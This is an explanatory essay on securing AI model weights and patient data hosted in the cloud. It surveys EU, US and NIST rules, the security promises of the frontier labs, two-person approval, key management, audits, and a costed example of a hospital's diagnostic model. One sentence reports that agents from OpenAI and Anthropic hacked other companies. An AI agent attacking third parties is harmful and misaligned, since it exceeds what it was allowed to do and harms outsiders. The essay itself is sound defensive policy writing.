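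Other guidance is broader. A later NSA paper on supply chains lists infrastructure and outside services as parts of an AI system that can introduce risk, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and is meant to contribute to a European technical standard.

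NIST, the US standards institute, is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI through "overlays". Federal agencies must use the catalogue, and many companies choose to. An overlay is a selection of the controls that matter for one kind of system, with guidance on how to apply them. This should let organisations fit the catalogue to their own risks, according to Mondaq's *NIST releases draft framework for AI cybersecurity, solicits public comment*.

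NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The overlays will address model weights, among other components. In January, NIST (2026) published an outline of the predictive AI overlay, which is probably the closest fit for a hospital's diagnostic model. The project's page listed no finished overlays on 20 October 2026. Its latest update announced the project's new name, adopted because an executive order had required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

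### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A code of practice offers developers one way to comply, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the security measures. The independent experts whom the Commission appointed to draft it assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations.

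A company that signs the code agrees to keep a register of every device and location where unreleased weights are stored. It must encrypt stored weights, keep the keys on a dedicated security chip, and decrypt the weights only into memory that does not keep its contents without power. Decrypting them only there would avoid leaving readable copies on the server's own drives, which make disposal risky. The company must also run background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to the weights, and review at least every six months which people and programs may use them. Only staff who need to be in the data centre may enter it, and it must be searched regularly for intruders and hidden devices. A developer that rents its data centre would need to provide for these searches in its contract with the host.

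The code is less strict than this list makes it look. Each company decides which attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state, but the code refers to states only implicitly, as "other expected threat actors". Under the code, companies should use confidential computing "as appropriate" and get outside security reviews only if they lack the expertise themselves. They may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

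The security duties also end once a more capable model is available for anyone to download. If the best closed models are less than a year ahead of downloadable ones, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, many models will lose this protection within about a year. Ending the duties then is sensible if the only concern is dangerous capabilities, since an attacker could download the better model, but the owner may still have commercial reasons to protect the old one.

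The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives a report on each model by the time it goes on sale, or up to 15 working days later if the Office agrees. The report, which the public does not necessarily see, must explain how the company's security compares with standards such as RAND's and justify any measures the company has replaced. The code's incident rules also give signatories five days to report a serious breach, including the theft of weights.

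The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. It can now test models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most capable models. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies but said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how they protect their buildings (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

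These questions address the right subject, but a written answer is still a company's own account. To check it, the Office would need people who can inspect a security system. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The code's drafters had called for 100 in the safety unit.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office is also looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. None of these accounts mentions a finding about how well any company protects its weights.

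Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed.

### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or copying by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply by carrying out a modest plan. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

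SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Under the EU code, developers would have to report a theft that caused neither, but this part of the Californian law would not require it.

Illinois has gone further by requiring outside checks. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large AI companies to have plans for reducing risk and to undergo an independent audit every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The audits cover the safety practices behind frontier models, according to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026). How much the audits reveal about stored weights will depend on whether auditors examine storage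 and access or mostly read documents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

The US government has dropped two rules that dealt directly with model weights. A 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected their weights, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An export rule published that same month would have controlled where companies could send the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the government withdrew it in May. Congress later used the defence act for 2026 to tell the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys. Those requirements would apply only to military contractors.

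Laws on health data matter far more for a hospital's diagnostic model, which falls outside all of these rules for frontier developers. In the United States, a cloud provider that stores patient records must sign a contract accepting duties under the health privacy law HIPAA, even if the records are encrypted and the provider has no key. In the EU, data protection law requires a contract that obliges the host to delete or return the data when the service ends. Regulators can check both contracts, but often do so only after a complaint or a breach.

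The EU will eventually regulate the hospital's model as well, because diagnostic software usually counts as a medical device. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the EU has postponed the AI Act's security requirements for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. In the meantime, a company that builds on a large general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office if it thinks the model's developer has neglected cybersecurity.

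### What the leading laboratories promise

The table compares the frameworks that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published in 2025 with Anthropic's 2025 policy and its 2026 replacement.

| Developer | Protection it describes | Condition or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Stops criminals, corporate spies, most insiders and states that attack many targets at once | Excludes states that single it out, and sophisticated insiders |
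| Anthropic, 2026 | Similar protection, plus public goals for improving it | Drops the promise to pause if protection falls short |
| OpenAI | A "High" standard of security for models that could cause severe harm | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 for most dangerous capabilities; SL3 or SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research | Calls these levels recommendations, and may not adopt them if other developers don't |
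| Meta | Access for a small team, with protection against hacking and copying | For its most dangerous models, as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |

Anthropic's policy changed the most. Its earlier versions set a level of protection for each level of model capability, and Anthropic promised to stop training or deploying a model if it could not provide that protection. It had already narrowed the promise in May 2025, days before the stricter protections took effect, by excluding protection against insiders with lasting access to the systems that process model weights.

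The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some firm commitments with public goals on which Anthropic will report its progress, and adds regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that one company could not reach the highest levels of security without government help, which matches RAND's view of SL5. But the new policy is a weaker promise, because the old one gave outsiders a clearer way to tell whether the company had broken its word. Anthropic's reported controls have still become stronger, since it tightened the limits on outgoing traffic two months later.

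OpenAI's June 2024 article *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* is the most useful description of protection for a model owner that rents its machines, because OpenAI's research systems ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI wrote that access to stored research weights needed approval from more than one person. Private connections kept the storage off the open internet, and the research systems could send data only to approved addresses. An internal service granted permissions only for a limited time. The article does not explain how OpenAI protected the weights from Microsoft's staff.

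Google DeepMind's plans are the easiest to compare with an outside standard because it ties them to RAND's security levels. Google also runs many of its own data centres, so it depends less than OpenAI or Anthropic on another company's guards and administrators, and its own insiders account for more of the risk.

All four companies allow themselves to do less if rivals do less or the cost is too high. This fits Nevo's argument that competition discourages spending on security, and is a reason to prefer a legal minimum to voluntary promises. SB 53 does not set such a minimum. The EU code requires signatories to plan for insiders and non-state outsiders but does not specify how capable an attacker they must be able to stop.

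Gekker and colleagues write that governments, AI companies and other businesses have not yet adopted systematic security practices for AI. The specialists they consulted ranked developing methods for auditing AI companies as the seventh-highest priority, which implies that they did not think adequate methods existed.

### Limiting access and requiring two people

Most of these documents start from least privilege, the rule that each person or program should have only the access its task requires. A data scientist may need to read training images but not to overwrite the model in use. The serving program needs to read one model, not to list every bucket. The cloud services that researchers attacked often broke this rule by default, so a model's owner has to replace the default accounts as well as write rules for its staff. Permissions also need regular review because people change jobs.

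Two-person approval is for actions that one person should never be able to take alone, such as exporting the weights. An employee requests access and gives a reason, and a colleague approves the request. The system then records both names and issues a credential that expires after perhaps an hour.

Suppose that each of n people who can reach the weights has a 1% chance of being willing to steal them, and that these chances are independent. If one person is enough, the chance that a theft is possible is

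1 − 0.99^n

If a theft needs two willing people, the chance falls to

1 − 0.99^n − n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1)

| People with access | Any one can copy the weights | Two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% |

Cutting access from 20 people to five reduces the risk by almost 75%, and requiring two people reduces it by more than 90%. The two measures work best together.

The calculation is too favourable for several reasons. Someone who trusts a colleague may approve a request without reading it, in which case one dishonest person is enough. An outsider might steal two people's credentials. An administrator who can switch off the approval rule does not need a partner, so changes to the rule must also require two people.

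### Who holds the key

An owner can prevent the host from decrypting a stored file by encrypting it before upload, but many cloud services need to read the file. Some providers offer a compromise, often called external key management. The provider encrypts each file with a separate data key, then the owner's hardware security module (HSM), in another building, encrypts that data key with a master key that never leaves the HSM. To open the file, the provider sends the encrypted data key to the HSM, which decrypts and returns it if the owner's rules allow.

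The owner can therefore refuse or log every request, and can lock all the files at once by disconnecting the HSM. This protects the stored copies if an intruder reaches the provider's disks or a court orders the provider to hand over what it has. But once the HSM has released a data key, the provider's machine holds both the key and the file, and a dishonest provider could keep either. If the HSM fails, every file also becomes unreadable until the HSM is repaired.

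For a model in daily use, external encryption keys mainly let the owner keep a record of access and cut it off. They are more useful for files that the host seldom has to decrypt.

### Logs, entry controls and contracts

AWS's standard log records actions such as creating a storage bucket or changing its permissions, but by default it does not record each time somebody reads a file. The owner has to turn on and pay for a more detailed log to capture those reads. Without it, a thief with a stolen credential could download the model and leave no entry in the standard log. The owner should send the logs to a separate account, where the people whose actions they record cannot edit them.

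Entry controls at a data centre typically include guards, badges, cameras, fingerprint or iris readers, and double doors that admit one person at a time. Visitor escorts and records of opened racks are more relevant to the memory-bus attacks, which require someone to fit a device inside a server. A colocation customer can inspect its cage and ask to see those records, but a public-cloud customer generally cannot visit the building and has to rely on an auditor.

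Contracts can settle some questions that technology cannot. The most useful terms for a model's owner cover:

- the countries where the host may keep the files, including backups and temporary copies
- which of the host's staff and subcontractors may gain access, and for what reason
- how soon the host must report a breach, and which logs it will share
- how and when the host will delete every copy

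Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid order can require an American provider to hand over data it controls in another country, even if the contract specifies where the data is stored. Google Cloud's standard terms allow up to 180 days for deletion, though an owner that encrypted the files itself can destroy the key on the first day. For other risks, a contract mostly lets the owner sue the provider after a loss, as an OVHcloud customer did when a fire destroyed its backup.

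### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits test

When asked about their security, cloud providers usually offer two documents, one of which is a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm writes the report after examining the company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security and can also cover availability and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report is more informative because the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. For example, the auditor might choose 25 employees who left and check that the company closed their accounts on time.

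ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate shows that a company assesses its risks, chooses controls, assigns responsibility and corrects problems. The standard lists 93 possible controls, and the company can leave some out if it explains why. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller checks every year.

Both audits are reasonable evidence that a host is organised and does routine work reliably, which matters because old accounts and forgotten permissions cause real breaches. But neither requires anyone to try to steal a model, find an unknown flaw in the software that separates customers, or attach a probe to a server's memory. Hugging Face advertised a Type 2 report before the 2026 intrusion, in which a shared account had full control of several clusters. The audits still have value despite this failure, but it shows that they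 can miss serious weaknesses.

An audit can also cover less than a customer expects. A small company that runs models on rented machines may exclude its cloud provider from the report, so the customer needs that provider's report too. SOC 2 reports list tasks that customers must do themselves, such as removing former employees' access. A model's owner should check which services and buildings the audit covered, what period it tested, and which exceptions the auditor found. A penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, is a more direct test of whether a model could be stolen, though it covers only the systems and the few weeks that the contract allows.

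### A hospital's diagnostic model

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a 140 GB model on 2 TB of patients' scans and reports, and stores both the model and the data in a public cloud. It rents four GPUs at $2 an hour each, about $5,840 a month, and pays 2.3 cents per gigabyte each month for storage, about $49. Staff time costs $80 an hour. These prices are assumptions, but they are close enough to show which protections are expensive.

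| Control | What it is meant to stop | Extra cost per month | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate roles, short-lived credentials and phishing-resistant logins | One stolen password opening everything | $160 (two hours of review) | An intruder inside the serving program, which must be able to read the model |
| A key in the provider's key service, under the hospital's rules | An intruder who may read files but not use the key | $1 | The host, which stores the key |
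| Two-person approval for exporting, replacing or deleting files | One dishonest or deceived employee | $267 (20 requests of ten minutes) | Two people working together; careless approval |
| A log of every read, in a separate account | Theft that nobody notices | $325 (four hours of review and $5 in fees) | Copies that the provider makes outside the hospital's account |
| A signed hash, checked before loading | A swapped or altered model | Almost nothing | A backdoor added before signing; changes in memory |
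| A cap on outgoing traffic | Fast copying from the serving machine | Almost nothing after set-up | Slow leaks of small files |
| An encrypted, unchangeable copy in a distant region | Fire, war, or an intruder who deletes files | $49, plus $43 once | Loss of the key |
| Confidential computing on whole GPUs | The host's administrators and neighbouring tenants | About $180 if well tuned, $3,700 if not | Someone with a device inside the building |
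| External keys in two rented HSMs | Access to stored files through the host alone | $2,190 | The copy in use; failure of both HSMs |

The first seven controls cost about $800 a month, or 14% of what the hospital already pays for computing and storage. Nearly $750 of that is staff time. Even if the training data consists of four million files, logging one read of each would cost only $4, assuming a fee of 10 cents per 100,000 reads. I would start with these seven because they deal with the kinds of attack that appear most often in the public record and require no unusual hardware.

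The external keys cost more than those seven controls together. For its archive, the hospital can get most of the benefit of external keys at almost no cost by encrypting the training data before upload and decrypting it only when it retrains the model. Confidential computing is worth trying if the provider offers a well-tuned version. If keeping the same speed would take 64% more GPUs, a hospital could reasonably spend the money on something else.

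If an attacker tricks a data scientist into revealing a password, the phishing-resistant login should stop most attempts to use it. If the attacker instead takes over the scientist's laptop during a working session, they can see whatever the scientist's role allows, which includes some of the scans but not the model. Copying the whole archive requires a second person's approval. An unusual number of reads raises an alert, but this helps only if someone is on duty to answer it.

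Patients' records remain harder to protect than the model. Under the traffic cap in the earlier calculation, an intruder would need almost 1,300 years to copy the weights but could smuggle out 100 patient reports of 500 words every day, or more than 36,000 a year. The hospital has to rely on permissions, logs and prompt software updates to prevent that, and should avoid keeping reports on the serving machine after the model has answered.

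The hospital also cannot stop depending on the provider. A flaw in the provider's model-serving platform could expose the platform's copy of the model, as Unit 42 showed by attacking Vertex AI in a test account, and the hospital might learn of it only from a security bulletin. Someone inside the data centre with the right equipment could defeat even confidential computing, though this seems an unlikely way to attack a hospital. A court could order the hospital itself to produce the files. A signature would not reveal a backdoor that an employee had added before signing.
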